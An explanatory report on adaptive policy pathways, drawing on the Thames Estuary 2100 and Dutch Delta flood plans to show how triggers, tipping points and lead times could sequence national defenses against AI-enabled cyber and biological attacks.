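# Adaptive policy pathways for AI defense: when to move from generic to threat-specific measures

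## What adaptive pathways are, and what counts as a generic or a tailored defense

Adaptive policy pathways are plans for people who must act before they know what they will face. Such a plan starts with measures that help in many possible futures, then lists later measures and the observations that will trigger each one. Water planners, chiefly in the Netherlands and around the Thames Estuary, developed the method to cope with rising seas. It could also guide defense against AI-enabled threats, which are attacks that people carry out with help from AI models, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a dangerous pathogen.

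Anyone planning AI defense has to divide money and staff between tailored and generic defenses. A tailored defense usually works best against the threat it was built for, but the planner may build it for the wrong threat. Generic defenses are a safer investment because they help against many threats, though they may be too weak against a serious attack. Adaptive pathways let the planner postpone part of this choice without simply waiting to see what happens.

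### Generic and tailored defenses

A generic defense helps against many threats, even when no one knows which will come, while a tailored defense is built against one identified threat. In computer security, routine software updating is generic and a patch for one known flaw is tailored. In public health, a stock of protective masks is generic and a vaccine for one pathogen is tailored.

The difference between generic and tailored defenses is one of degree, as these examples show. A routine of monthly updates protects against many attacks, but each update consists of patches for particular flaws, so the routine works by delivering tailored defenses. Masks help against airborne pathogens but do very little against one in the drinking water. The yearly influenza vaccine is in the middle, since manufacturers aim it at the few strains that experts expect to circulate.

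One way to place a measure on this scale is by how much a planner must know before work on it can begin. Masks require only the belief that some airborne disease may come, while a vaccine requires someone to identify the pathogen first, which tends to happen late. A planner can still buy part of a tailored defense early. For example, a factory that can switch quickly between vaccines is useful before anyone knows which one it will have to make.

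### Deep uncertainty, and why a fixed plan fails under it

Adaptive pathways are for cases in which planners cannot put good odds on each threat. If they could, they would have little need for a special method, because they could weight what each defense would save by the likelihood of its threat and buy the best mix. Such cases involve deep uncertainty, which the American research institute RAND defines in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: how the driving forces in a system relate to one another, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes.

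AI-enabled threats meet all of these criteria. Specialists disagree about how the system works, including whether a better model helps an attacker more than it helps a defender who has the same model. They also disagree about when models will reach a given level of skill, and about how much delay or secrecy is worth accepting to lower a risk. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes governments that have to decide across several plausible trajectories of AI progress through 2030, and therefore argues for adaptive risk management over static compliance rules.

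*Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2015) uses a finer scale, with four levels of uncertainty. At the first, planners admit some uncertainty but do not measure it. At the second, statistics describe it well enough. At the third, planners can list the plausible futures but cannot say how probable each one is, and at the fourth they know only that they do not know. The paper reserves the name "deep uncertainty" for the fourth level, although its definition of the term, which is nearly the same as RAND's, seems to fit the third as well. Both levels matter for AI defense. Planners can prepare tailored measures against widely recognized threats even without agreed odds, but only generic measures offer any protection at first against threats nobody has foreseen.

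Planners usually pick the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and choose the measures that do best in it. Walker warns that even small departures from the forecast can quickly ruin such a plan's performance. For example, a health ministry that spent its whole budget on vaccines for the three pathogens it thought most likely would have nothing to offer against a fourth. Adding scenarios helps less than planners might hope, because even a few well-made ones leave out most of what could happen.

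Planners can respond in several ways. They can prepare for the worst case, which is expensive and can still leave them unprepared for what happens. They can focus on recovering quickly. They can look for measures, such as generic defenses, that hold up over the widest possible range of conditions, which Walker calls static robustness. Or they can plan from the start to change course as conditions change, which Walker calls dynamic robustness. Adaptive pathways take this last approach, though they normally begin with measures chosen for static robustness.

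### Where the method came from

The oldest part of the approach is a RAND technique that began in military planning. RAND published a report titled *Assumption-Based Planning for Army 21* in 1992, and Dewar and colleagues published *Assumption-Based Planning* in 1993. Planners using the technique identify the assumptions on which an existing plan depends and use signposts to show when one of them is starting to fail. In 2001 Walker and colleagues extended the technique to the design of new plans and called it adaptive policymaking. The planner writes a basic plan, adds measures that protect it from foreseeable weaknesses, and sets critical values for the signposts that trigger prepared responses. Some responses defend the plan without changing it, and others correct it. If the plan's basic assumptions have clearly failed, the planner reassesses the whole plan.

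Dutch researchers took a different approach. New national climate scenarios had forced the Netherlands to change regulations and update plans, and the government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any one set of scenarios. Kwadijk and colleagues (2010) therefore started with the measure and asked under what conditions it would stop working, such as how much sea-level rise a barrier can withstand. They then used scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. This way, a new scenario changes the expected date but not the condition.

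*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), combined the two approaches. It found that adaptive policymaking offered little guidance on the order in which to take measures. Dutch work on pathways showed the order very clearly but did not explain how to turn it into a plan that an authority could carry out. The combined method takes its sequences of measures from the Dutch work and its monitoring and prepared responses from American adaptive policymaking.

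It is harder to establish how well the method works. In their 2013 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues applied it to water management around the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, but with so many simplifications that they presented the result as an illustration and a first tentative test. They also repeated a warning from Dewar and colleagues that no short trial can prove a planning method, and that watching a single plan for decades proves little unless a competing plan runs beside it.

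### Signposts, triggers, tipping points and lead time

An example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose that a group of hospitals installs software updates once a month, and that its objective is to have every fix in place before criminals start to exploit the flaw. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A **signpost** is a quantity that planners monitor to learn whether the plan must change. The hospitals could monitor how many days typically pass between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks that use it.

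A **tipping point** (short for "adaptation tipping point") is the condition under which a measure no longer meets the plan's objective. Monthly updating reaches it once attacks typically begin within 30 days. A measure can reach its tipping point without any sudden change in the outside world. A less strict objective, such as having nine in ten fixes installed in time, would move the tipping point.

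**Lead time** is the time from the decision to start a measure until it protects anyone. For example, the hospitals' next measure might be a team that installs emergency fixes for individual flaws within two days. If hiring the team and testing its procedures takes six months, the lead time is six months.

A **trigger** is the value of a signpost at which a pre-specified measure should start. If the interval before the first attacks is shrinking by five days a month, it will shrink by 30 days in the six months the hospitals need to build their team. The trigger therefore has to be at least 60 days, so that the team is ready by the time the interval falls to 30. Hospitals that started building only then would spend half a year without adequate protection.

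The general rule is that the trigger must come earlier than the tipping point by at least the lead time:

*time of trigger ≤ time of tipping point − lead time*

The words "at least" are there because lead time starts only when the decision is made, and an organization may need weeks before that to notice that a signpost has passed its threshold and to agree on what the reading means.

The early literature made this distinction less firmly, and the 2013 paper describes a family resemblance between triggers and tipping points. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) define the decision node as the latest moment at which planners can start the next measure and still avoid a gap. They find it by working backwards from the tipping point. Its position depends on the measure and on what is already in place, since planners may have to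 remove an older measure first or may be able to build on it.

### The metro map

Planners usually draw their pathways like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each measure has its own line. Terminals mark tipping points, where a measure stops being good enough, and transfer stations mark where the planner can switch to another measure. Every route on the map meets the plan's minimum standard.

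The example in Haasnoot and colleagues' 2013 paper covers 100 years and has four possible actions, labeled A to D. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, so the planner has to choose early.

| Measure | How long it meets the targets | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | About four years | A, B, C or D |
| A | The full 100 years in every scenario | None needed |
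| B | About five years | A, C or D |
| C | The full 100 years, except in scenario X | In scenario X: A, B or D |
| D | The full 100 years in every scenario | None needed |

The lines on the map form nine routes. A scorecard beside the map rates each route by its costs, its effect on the targets and its side effects. These ratings would give a planner the reasons not to choose A or D straight away. Action B is a stopgap that soon needs a further step, so the money spent on it may be wasted. Action C is the closest on the map to a generic defense. It does well in every future except scenario X, so a planner who chooses it has good reason to watch for early signs of that scenario.

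Read literally, the drawing would have planners start the next measure too late, because it places the transfers at the tipping points. The 2018 version adds decision nodes before the tipping points. When action D follows C, the decision node is almost at the tipping point, because D can use what C has already put in place. The horizontal axis can also show changing conditions instead of years. A map for AI defense might show what models can do along the axis, with one row of dates underneath for fast progress and another for slow, so that a revised forecast would change the dates but not the map.

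### How far anyone has applied it to AI

A decade after the merger, *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers on pathways. About half of the case studies include a drawing of their pathways, and 61 percent of the drawings are metro maps. Coastal management is the largest field with 50 papers, followed by agriculture and forestry with 36. AI is not among the policy domains in the review. On its own, this is weak evidence that pathways have not been applied to AI, because Haasnoot and colleagues collected their papers in August 2023 and searched mainly among works that cite three founding texts on climate adaptation.

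By then, writers on AI governance had taken an interest in the wider family of methods for deep uncertainty. *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed a computer model in which governments, companies and users act as separate agents. Analysts would run candidate policies through tens of thousands of scenarios, find where each one fails, and look for combinations of measures that perform acceptably in most scenarios. The essay sketched how this might work for fairness and existential risk but did not build either model. In the discussion that followed, its author wrote that nobody had yet used these methods for AI governance.

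Later work has come closer. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow the principles of adaptive management from climate policy, and points out that prominent AI governance frameworks already allow for change. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes its AI risk management framework as a living document. But a promise to revise a document is much weaker than a trigger, because no particular observation obliges anyone to act.

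The nearest approach is *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by Mengesha (2026). The large AI developers' safety policies have triggers that impose stricter safety requirements when a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal to each company and deal with one type of hazard at a time, so they don't cover, say, a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety controls. The policies also lack signposts outside the company and adaptation pathways that anyone has committed to in advance. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their thresholds, planned actions and resources for a common set of scenarios.

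The registry is still a proposal, like most work on applying pathways to AI defense. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a plan that sequences defenses against AI-enabled threats and gives each one a tipping point, a lead time and a trigger.

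## How the Thames and Dutch flood plans set and revised their triggers

Flood authorities have run adaptive plans for more than a decade, so there is a record of the dates they set, the dates they later moved, and their reasons. The fullest record comes from Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The Environment Agency, which manages tidal flooding in England, published the plan with its partners in 2012. The Dutch Delta Programme covers all of the Netherlands and more kinds of water problem, and it finished its second full review in September 2026.

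### The Thames plan of 2012

London is most at risk when a North Sea storm pushes extra water into the estuary on top of a high tide. About 330 kilometers of walls and embankments, along with nine major barriers and gates, hold back these storm tides. The best known is the Thames Barrier, which can close off the river at Woolwich, in east London. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the plan's first five-year review, reports that the planners' working assumption was 90 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100. They chose measures that later planners could adapt to a rise of as much as 2.7 meters.

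The Agency decided in advance how high each stretch of wall must be in each phase of the plan. Those heights stay the same, but the Agency brings the dates for reaching them forward if projected sea-level rise increases and pushes them back if it decreases. After a much larger change, the Agency would consider switching to a different pathway.

Environment Agency staff monitor ten signposts, which they call indicators of change. Five describe the water and the defenses: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, and the operation of the barriers. The other five are the people and property at risk, erosion, habitat, the river's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. Staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, under the schedule in the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

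Only a few of the indicators have fixed numerical thresholds. At least 98 percent of the walls should be in their required condition, tide forecasts should be accurate to within 20 centimeters by 2040, and the Barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average. For most of the rest, staff compare changes in the estuary with the plan's predictions and recalculate the deadlines if the two no longer match. The working triggers of the Thames plan are therefore mostly dates rather than tide-gauge readings.

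### Two ways for the Barrier to stop being good enough

The walls upstream of the Barrier, in central and west London, are lower than those downstream. They are high enough for everyday tides, and the Agency closes the Barrier whenever it forecasts a tide that would spill over them. As the sea rises, more tides reach that level and the Barrier closes more often. Each closure delays ships and leaves less time for maintenance. The limit of 50 closures a year is the Agency's estimate of how often the Barrier can close and still be reliable.

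The Barrier therefore has two tipping points. It now protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but the Agency expects it to be too low to meet the required standard by about 2070, and it would then need to be upgraded or replaced. Long before that, it may have to close too often. It would then need higher walls upstream, so that the Agency could leave the gates open during bigger tides.

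These dates also depend on each other. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* gives the example of raising the upriver defenses, which would let the Barrier work for longer before it needs improving. Heavier use than expected wears out the defenses and brings the thresholds forward. Delaying one measure may also make the next one urgent.

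### What changed in 2023

The first review, in 2016, changed nothing. The estuary was developing roughly as the plan had predicted, and the Agency left all the deadlines where they were. The second review ended in April 2023 with a revised plan, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes. Together with the current deadlines in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, they give this picture:

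| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defenses downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defenses upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defenses a second time | 2100 | 2090 |

Official statements in 2023 cited accelerating sea-level rise and improved climate models as reasons for the earlier dates. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) instead reports that sea level was rising at the rates the original plan had anticipated, which was a reason to keep the 2070 date, and that more frequent operation of the Barrier was the reason to start work upstream earlier.

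Measurements from the estuary support only half of that account. In its ten-year monitoring review, also titled *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency found that the sea was rising at about the rate in the original plan, but it found no statistically significant increase in the number of Barrier closures. So neither sea level nor closures would yet have forced a change.

The forecast had changed. The Agency had adopted the highest scenario in the 2018 UK climate projections, in which the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rises 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100. It had also adopted a higher starting level for the spring tides it uses to predict closures. It then commissioned a better model, which it built with the University of Southampton in 2021 and 2022. Brand and Haigh describe the model in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. It simulates many possible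 combinations of sea level, storm surge, river flow and forecasting error, and gives a range of closure numbers for future years. It also includes the natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than in others. Brand and Haigh say the tool led to the move from 2065 to 2050, because of the updated climate data and the expected effect of those tidal peaks on closures.

The explanations conflict mostly because they mix up measurements with forecasts. Sea-level rise had accelerated, but only by about as much as the planners had allowed for. Closures had not clearly increased, but the Agency now expected them to reach the limit of 50 a year much sooner.

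The new date depends heavily on the forecast. The tide gauge at Southend recorded an average rise of 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018, or about 10 centimeters in total. To reach 1.15 meters by 2100, the sea would have to rise by an average of almost 13 millimeters a year from 2018 onward, more than three times as fast. The Agency noted that the current rate is comparable to the high scenario's rate at this stage, but warned that this might not continue. It chose this scenario as a precaution because so much is at risk in the area.

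Downstream of the Barrier, the projection in the same review was also higher, but a better analysis of past storm tides had lowered the baseline the Agency measures from. On their own, these two changes might have allowed a later deadline than 2040. The Agency kept 2040 but increased the time allowed for planning the work from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planners therefore have to start between 2025 and 2030, when previously they could have waited until 2035.

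The deadline for deciding on the Barrier itself also moved because of lead time. London still needs the new option by 2070, but the Agency raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It therefore moved the deadline for choosing the option from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The change did not depend on sea level, so tide gauges could not have shown that it was needed.

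Planners could have estimated a similar figure from the Thames Barrier's own history. Pressure to build it began after the 1953 flood, construction started in 1974, and the Queen opened it in 1984, about 31 years after the flood.

### The price of keeping options open

In 2012 the planners favored two options for the end of the century: upgrading the existing Thames Barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. A later economic review found the costs and benefits of the options much closer together, so the Agency reconsidered the others. There are now seven options, four of which have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Barriers with a second set of gates and locks are too expensive to justify at present, although the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

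To keep its options open until it chooses, the Agency will need rights to land for every one of them, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It has marked out areas of interest of four square kilometers around Long Reach and seven around Gravesend Reach, and wants to secure the land it needs in time for 2050. Flood storage on the marshes would also require more reliable flood forecasts than the Agency has today.

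The plan also lowers the standard of protection in a few places so that the Barrier's gates last longer. The Agency currently closes the Barrier during some river floods to protect parts of west London, and it intends to stop doing this for smaller floods by 2035. Flood risk in those areas will rise unless the Agency and local communities find other ways to manage it.

### How soon monitoring can show a change

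Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen argued in 2018 that a signpost is useful only if it gives a clear signal before the decision node, the point when work on the next measure has to start. The Thames reviews show that this can be difficult even for a hazard that people have measured for more than a century.

Average sea level gives the clearest signal. The gauge at Southend recorded a rise of about 15 centimeters between 1911 and 2018, an average of 1.4 millimeters a year, but the rate since 1990 was 3.6 millimeters a year. On these figures, about two thirds of the rise came in the last quarter of the period. Rates from shorter records vary more. In the first review, the rate for 1999 to 2014 was 4.5 millimeters a year, slightly above the plan's projection. A planner who had treated that rate as a trigger would have brought the works forward based on 15 years of data, and the longer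 record in the next review would have weakened the case for doing so.

Trends are much harder to detect in the quantities that cause floods. The first review found no discernible trend in peak storm surges. The second found that 93 percent of the river flows the Agency analyzed had increased over 30 years, but the Agency could not tell whether the increases were lasting or came from natural variation. Records of 50 years or more showed persistent increases or decreases in about a third of the rivers' flows. Weirs and changes in land use probably account for most of these, so the planners could not have learned much about the climate even from a clear trend.

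The number of Barrier closures varies even more from year to year. From the Barrier's first use in 1982 until mid-2020, only eight years had more than five closures and only three had more than ten. One of those three, the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, had 50, which was exactly the limit. A plan based on single-year counts might have triggered work to raise walls all over London. Record winter rainfall and very high river flows caused that year's closures, and the first review concluded that the spike was not part of any existing trend. The limit is an average partly to avoid such false alarms, but an average takes many years to change, so a real increase could go unnoticed for a long time.

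The Agency deals with this by measuring average sea level, which changes smoothly, and using a model to work out how many closures will follow. This method gives decades more notice than counting closures, but it depends on the model being accurate.

Some of the monitoring failed. The first review had no wave data, no accurate measurement of intertidal habitat, and no results for the land-use planning indicator. The pandemic later stopped a survey of public attitudes. These gaps did little harm because the main deadlines did not depend on the missing data.

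One indicator, the share of walls in their required condition, did cross its threshold. It fell from 98.6 percent at the first review to 97.5 percent at the second, below the target of 98 percent. The Agency took this as a possible sign that the defenses were wearing out faster than it had assumed, probably because of age and climate change. It prioritized repairing the substandard walls in its own care and said it would work with the owners of the others.

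### A warning about the Barrier in August 2026

The Environment Agency published the summary of its next monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). That month, the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a much more urgent estimate for the Barrier from the *Financial Times*, which reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Its gates were closing more often than anticipated. The Agency did not confirm those dates, but its director for flood risk told the newspaper that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

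If the officials are right, the plan's timetable no longer works. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, so to have one by 2060 the government would have to decide by 2030, ten years ahead of the current deadline. To have one by 2050, it should have decided in 2020. Rosanes therefore writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the decision may have to be made imminently.

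The same reports put closures at the limit of 50 a year by 2035, but the upstream walls that are supposed to keep closures below that limit are not due to be raised until 2050. The Barrier would then close more often than the Agency considers manageable for up to 15 years, unless the Agency can cut closures in some other way, such as by no longer using the Barrier for smaller river floods. Rosanes also reports doubts inside the Agency about whether the upstream work is feasible, given how many landowners would have to take part.

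Funding is another obstacle. The officials put the cost of a replacement at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. The Environment Agency had promised to publish an investment strategy by 2025 proposing how to fund a new barrier, but according to Rosanes, there was still no mechanism in August 2026 for paying the £20 billion. A lead time that covers only design and construction leaves out the years a government spends looking for the money.

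This episode is awkward for the method, though not necessarily a failure of it. Three years after the plan was revised, officials reportedly told ministers that the Barrier might need replacing 10 to 20 years earlier than the plan said. The new dates are estimates that unnamed officials gave to a newspaper, so they deserve less weight than a published review. But monitoring is meant to give this kind of warning while there is still time to act, and this one came at least 24 years before the earliest of those dates. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly the government decides.

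### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands applies the same thinking to its whole water system. Its planners link short-term spending to long-term needs and keep alternative strategies available in case conditions change, an approach they call adaptive delta management. The government sets national policy in "delta decisions" on flood risk, fresh water and the layout of towns and land. Eight areas of the country carry out the work under "preferred strategies", which set out each area's planned measures and their order.

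These strategies include estimates of how long the present defenses will last, much like the tipping points in the Thames plan. According to the Delta Programme's *Preferred strategy for Rhine Estuary-Drecht Towns*, which covers the low-lying area around Rotterdam, the present system of dikes and movable storm surge barriers can continue until at least 2070.

The Dutch programme reassesses all its decisions and strategies every six years. Between reassessments, a "signal group" of experts from research institutes watches for developments that could require a change of strategy, such as new evidence on sea-level rise. The group's warnings rely on expert judgment. They are advisory, so they lead to measures only if officials are willing to listen.

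The latest six-year review began in mid-2023. Before it ended, the Delta Programme reported that all eight areas expected to adjust their strategies. Delta Commissioner Co Verdaas, who oversees the programme for the government, presented the result to the responsible minister on 7 September 2026. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from HHNK, the water board for the area north of Amsterdam, gives the review's main conclusion that the Netherlands must adapt to climate change faster and cannot continue on its present course. The review sorts existing choices into those that will last, those that could be improved, those that must be adjusted, and those for which officials should start preparing an alternative. It is the basis for the Delta Programme 2027.

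Much of the pressure in this review comes from fresh water and extreme weather. HHNK points to growing demand for water, salt entering the supply, and weather damage that present efforts will not prevent. Monitoring only sea level would have missed most of this. The broad review, held every six years, picked it up but took over three years, more than half the interval between reviews. The Thames review was slow as well. The Agency published its monitoring results in February 2021 and planned to release the new plan in 2022, but released it in April 2023. Planners can tolerate such delays when their deadlines are decades away.

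### Does the method work?

Neither plan has yet replaced one major measure with another because a trigger was reached, which is the hardest test. The Thames plan is still in its first phase, which lasts until 2035 and consists of maintaining the defenses and preparing for later work. So far it has involved monitoring and rescheduling.

The lack of a great flood in London since 2012 is almost no evidence that the Thames plan works. If the defenses protect the city against any storm tide less extreme than a 1 in 1,000 year event, the chance of getting through those 14 years without a worse one is about 98.6 percent. London would very probably have stayed dry with only upkeep of its existing walls.

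The planners' behavior is better evidence. They carried out the reviews, published the results, and moved the dates when the evidence called for it and not otherwise. Under the original timetable, London would have raised its upstream walls 15 years later than the Agency now thinks necessary. But ordinary plans also get revised, and a competent authority with a fixed plan might have noticed the new climate projections too. As Dewar and colleagues warned, without a rival plan for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the method. The studies that Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed in 2024 show that pathways have become popular with researchers, but that popularity doesn't show how much the method helps.

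The Thames case suggests that the scheduled review is the most important part of the method. Readings from the ten indicators did little by themselves to change the dates. The dates moved because scientists produced new projections, the Agency built a better model of closures, and planners realized that approval and construction would take longer than they had thought. A system that acted only when a signpost passed a preset value would have missed all of these developments. The scheduled review caught them because it required someone to re-examine the tipping points and lead times as well as the readings.

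### What made it easier on the Thames

The hazard itself gave the planners several advantages. The sea rises slowly, and people have measured it at Southend since 1911. It also doesn't adapt to the defenses, whereas a human attacker who met a raised wall would look for a lower one. The planners also had an agreed standard of protection and decades of notice. Even after the 2023 revision, the deadline for the upstream walls was 27 years away, so the Agency could be wrong by several years and still recover.

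Having one body in charge also helped. The Environment Agency runs the Barrier, monitors the estuary and writes the plan, so the people who read the signposts also revise the dates. It has less control over the fixed defenses. It maintains only 12 percent of them, or 39 percent by length, and the rest belong to landowners and other organizations. In London, an 1879 law lets the Agency do the maintenance when an owner refuses, and recover the cost. Outside the area this law covers, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defenses.

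## Mapping where generic defenses stop being enough and what comes next

The Thames planners had an agreed standard of protection and one main hazard to watch. An authority planning a country's defenses against AI-enabled attacks has neither, so it must first decide which attacks it is planning for and how much harm it will accept. It can then follow the steps Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013: finding the point at which each existing defense fails, listing the measures that could follow, drawing the routes between them, and deciding what to do now and what can wait.

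### Setting a limit on harm

The objective must include a number so that people can tell when a defense has stopped meeting it. For cyberattacks, the authority might decide that no attack should close more than 1 percent of the country's hospital beds for longer than a day. For biological attacks, it might set a maximum number of deaths from any one outbreak.

When policymakers keep their targets vague, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest testing several versions of the target to see how much each one changes the plan. The difference can be large. In their case study of the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake, they first estimated that existing policy would supply enough fresh water for about 30 years. Newer model results suggested that their pathways would allow a shortage only about once in 100 years. If the Dutch accepted a shortage every ten years, existing policy might last about 50 years.

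Targets that count activity are easier to agree on than limits on harm. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check both the sequence and the customer. By 2030, more than 80 percent of providers should do both, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are useful milestones, but a country could reach them and still suffer an attack with DNA from a company that does not screen, so the authority still needs a limit on harm.

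### Taking stock and finding the tipping points

The next step is to list the generic defenses already in place. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relevant indicators into vulnerability (conditions that expose a country to harm), coping capacity (what it can do right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (its longer-term preparations). Coping capacity includes, for instance, how widely organizations install patches against cyberattacks, and the medicine stockpiles and trained responders available for a biological attack.

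They tried the framework on Australia with public data and found several things to improve, including stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. But they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no ideal level to compare it with and no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which only show how a country compares with others. A limit on harm would provide a standard. For example, a stock of masks would be large enough if it kept deaths below the limit.

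A defense's tipping point can also depend on how many attacks come at once. A mask stockpile might be enough for one outbreak but not for three, and simultaneous outbreaks become more likely if AI increases the number of people able to attempt an attack. Estimates of when a defense will reach its tipping point can be rough. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that a measure will last about 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60. An AI plan could use the same kind of estimate, in months.

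At first, most of these estimates will be guesses, because efforts to build resilience against AI-enabled harm are uneven and largely untested. Organizations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, but there is little evidence on how well most resilience measures would work when AI is involved. Pandemic planners have a similar problem. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the systems for rapid activation as under-tested. The authority could improve the estimates with exercises, such as sending every hospital a harmless test patch and counting how many install it within a week.

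### Listing what could come next

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a systematic way to look for further measures. Adaptation reduces the harm that a given capability causes once it has spread, whereas much AI safety work tries to change what models can do or who can use them. Adaptive measures fall into three types: avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defense stops that use from causing initial damage, and remedy limits the consequences once damage occurs.

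DNA-synthesis screening is an avoidance measure, because it keeps a key material from the attacker. Patches are a defense measure, and offline backups are a remedy measure. The authority should worry if all of a country's measures belong to the same category, because a country that relied only on screening, for example, would have no other protection once someone got past it.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. A pathways map adds an order for the responses, a condition for starting each one, and lead times. Lead times can be longer than the technical work suggests. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

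The authority also has to record lock-ins, which are choices that rule out later ones. In the IJsselmeer case, installing large pumps to hold the lake at its present level would rule out raising the level later to store more water. Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is a more severe lock-in because nobody can recall the copies. Any defense that depends on restricting access to a capability stops working when someone publishes a comparable model.

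### A map for cyberattack

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives the best available estimate of lead time. Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is very good at finding software flaws. Software makers such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been all these defenders needed.

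| Measure | When it stops being enough | Lead time | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security practice, such as routine updates, two-step login and offline backups | Attacks typically begin before the next routine update | None where it is already in place | Targeted patch campaign |
| Targeted patch campaign for the most dangerous flaws | Defenders learn of the flaws too late to fix them first | A few weeks for prepared defenders (Leicht and Phillips-Robins) | Early access for defenders |
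| Early access for defenders to new AI models | Attackers get a comparable model before defenders finish patching | The same few weeks, plus the time to agree on access | Disconnecting or replacing systems that owners cannot patch in time |

The figure of a few weeks is a judgment rather than a measured patching time, and it applies to companies that control their own code. A hospital has a longer lead time because it has to wait for the manufacturer's patch, test it on its own equipment and then install it.

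Early access comes third in the table because it becomes necessary when patch campaigns are no longer enough, but the authority has to arrange it much earlier. It works only before a model's general release, and if the authority waited for patch campaigns to fail, attackers might already have the model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time to adapt. They also want governments to encourage AI companies to provide systems for defense, because defenders using the strongest models might fix flaws faster than attackers using widely available ones can exploit them.

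### A map for biological attack

Biological defenses take much longer to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure, unlike software patches, all have long lead times. They don't give figures, but they advise governments to set up pathogen surveillance and stock protective equipment ahead of time.

There are better figures for DNA-synthesis screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, describes a policy the US government issued on 5 November 2026. The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders. The government will phase it in over 340 days, until October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that extending the requirement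 to everyone else would take an act of Congress. One candidate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to write the rules.

CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes an international target to be able to deliver tests, treatments and vaccines within a little over three months of a global health emergency being declared. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged that this was not yet achievable in many areas.

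| Measure | When it stops being enough | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | The pathogen spreads by touch, food or water, or too fast for cleaner air to contain it | Long, with no figure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins) |
| Mask stocks | The outbreak outlasts the supply, or too few people wear them | Long, with no figure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins) |
| Broad surveillance | It detects outbreaks too late to keep deaths below the limit | No figure, but needed ahead of time (Leicht and Phillips-Robins) |
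| DNA-synthesis screening | Attackers can obtain dangerous DNA without a recognizable order | 340 days for federally funded US research (王); wide coverage is a goal for 2030 (Monrad and colleagues) |
| Pathogen-specific vaccine | The pathogen changes, or a different one appears | Target of about 100 days after an emergency is declared (CEPI) |

The 100-day vaccine target starts when an emergency is declared, so it leaves out the weeks in which doctors notice an outbreak and laboratories identify the pathogen. Protecting a population also takes longer than delivering the first doses. Ventilation, masks and surveillance have to limit the harm throughout this period, so the authority should size them for the realistic wait rather than the target.

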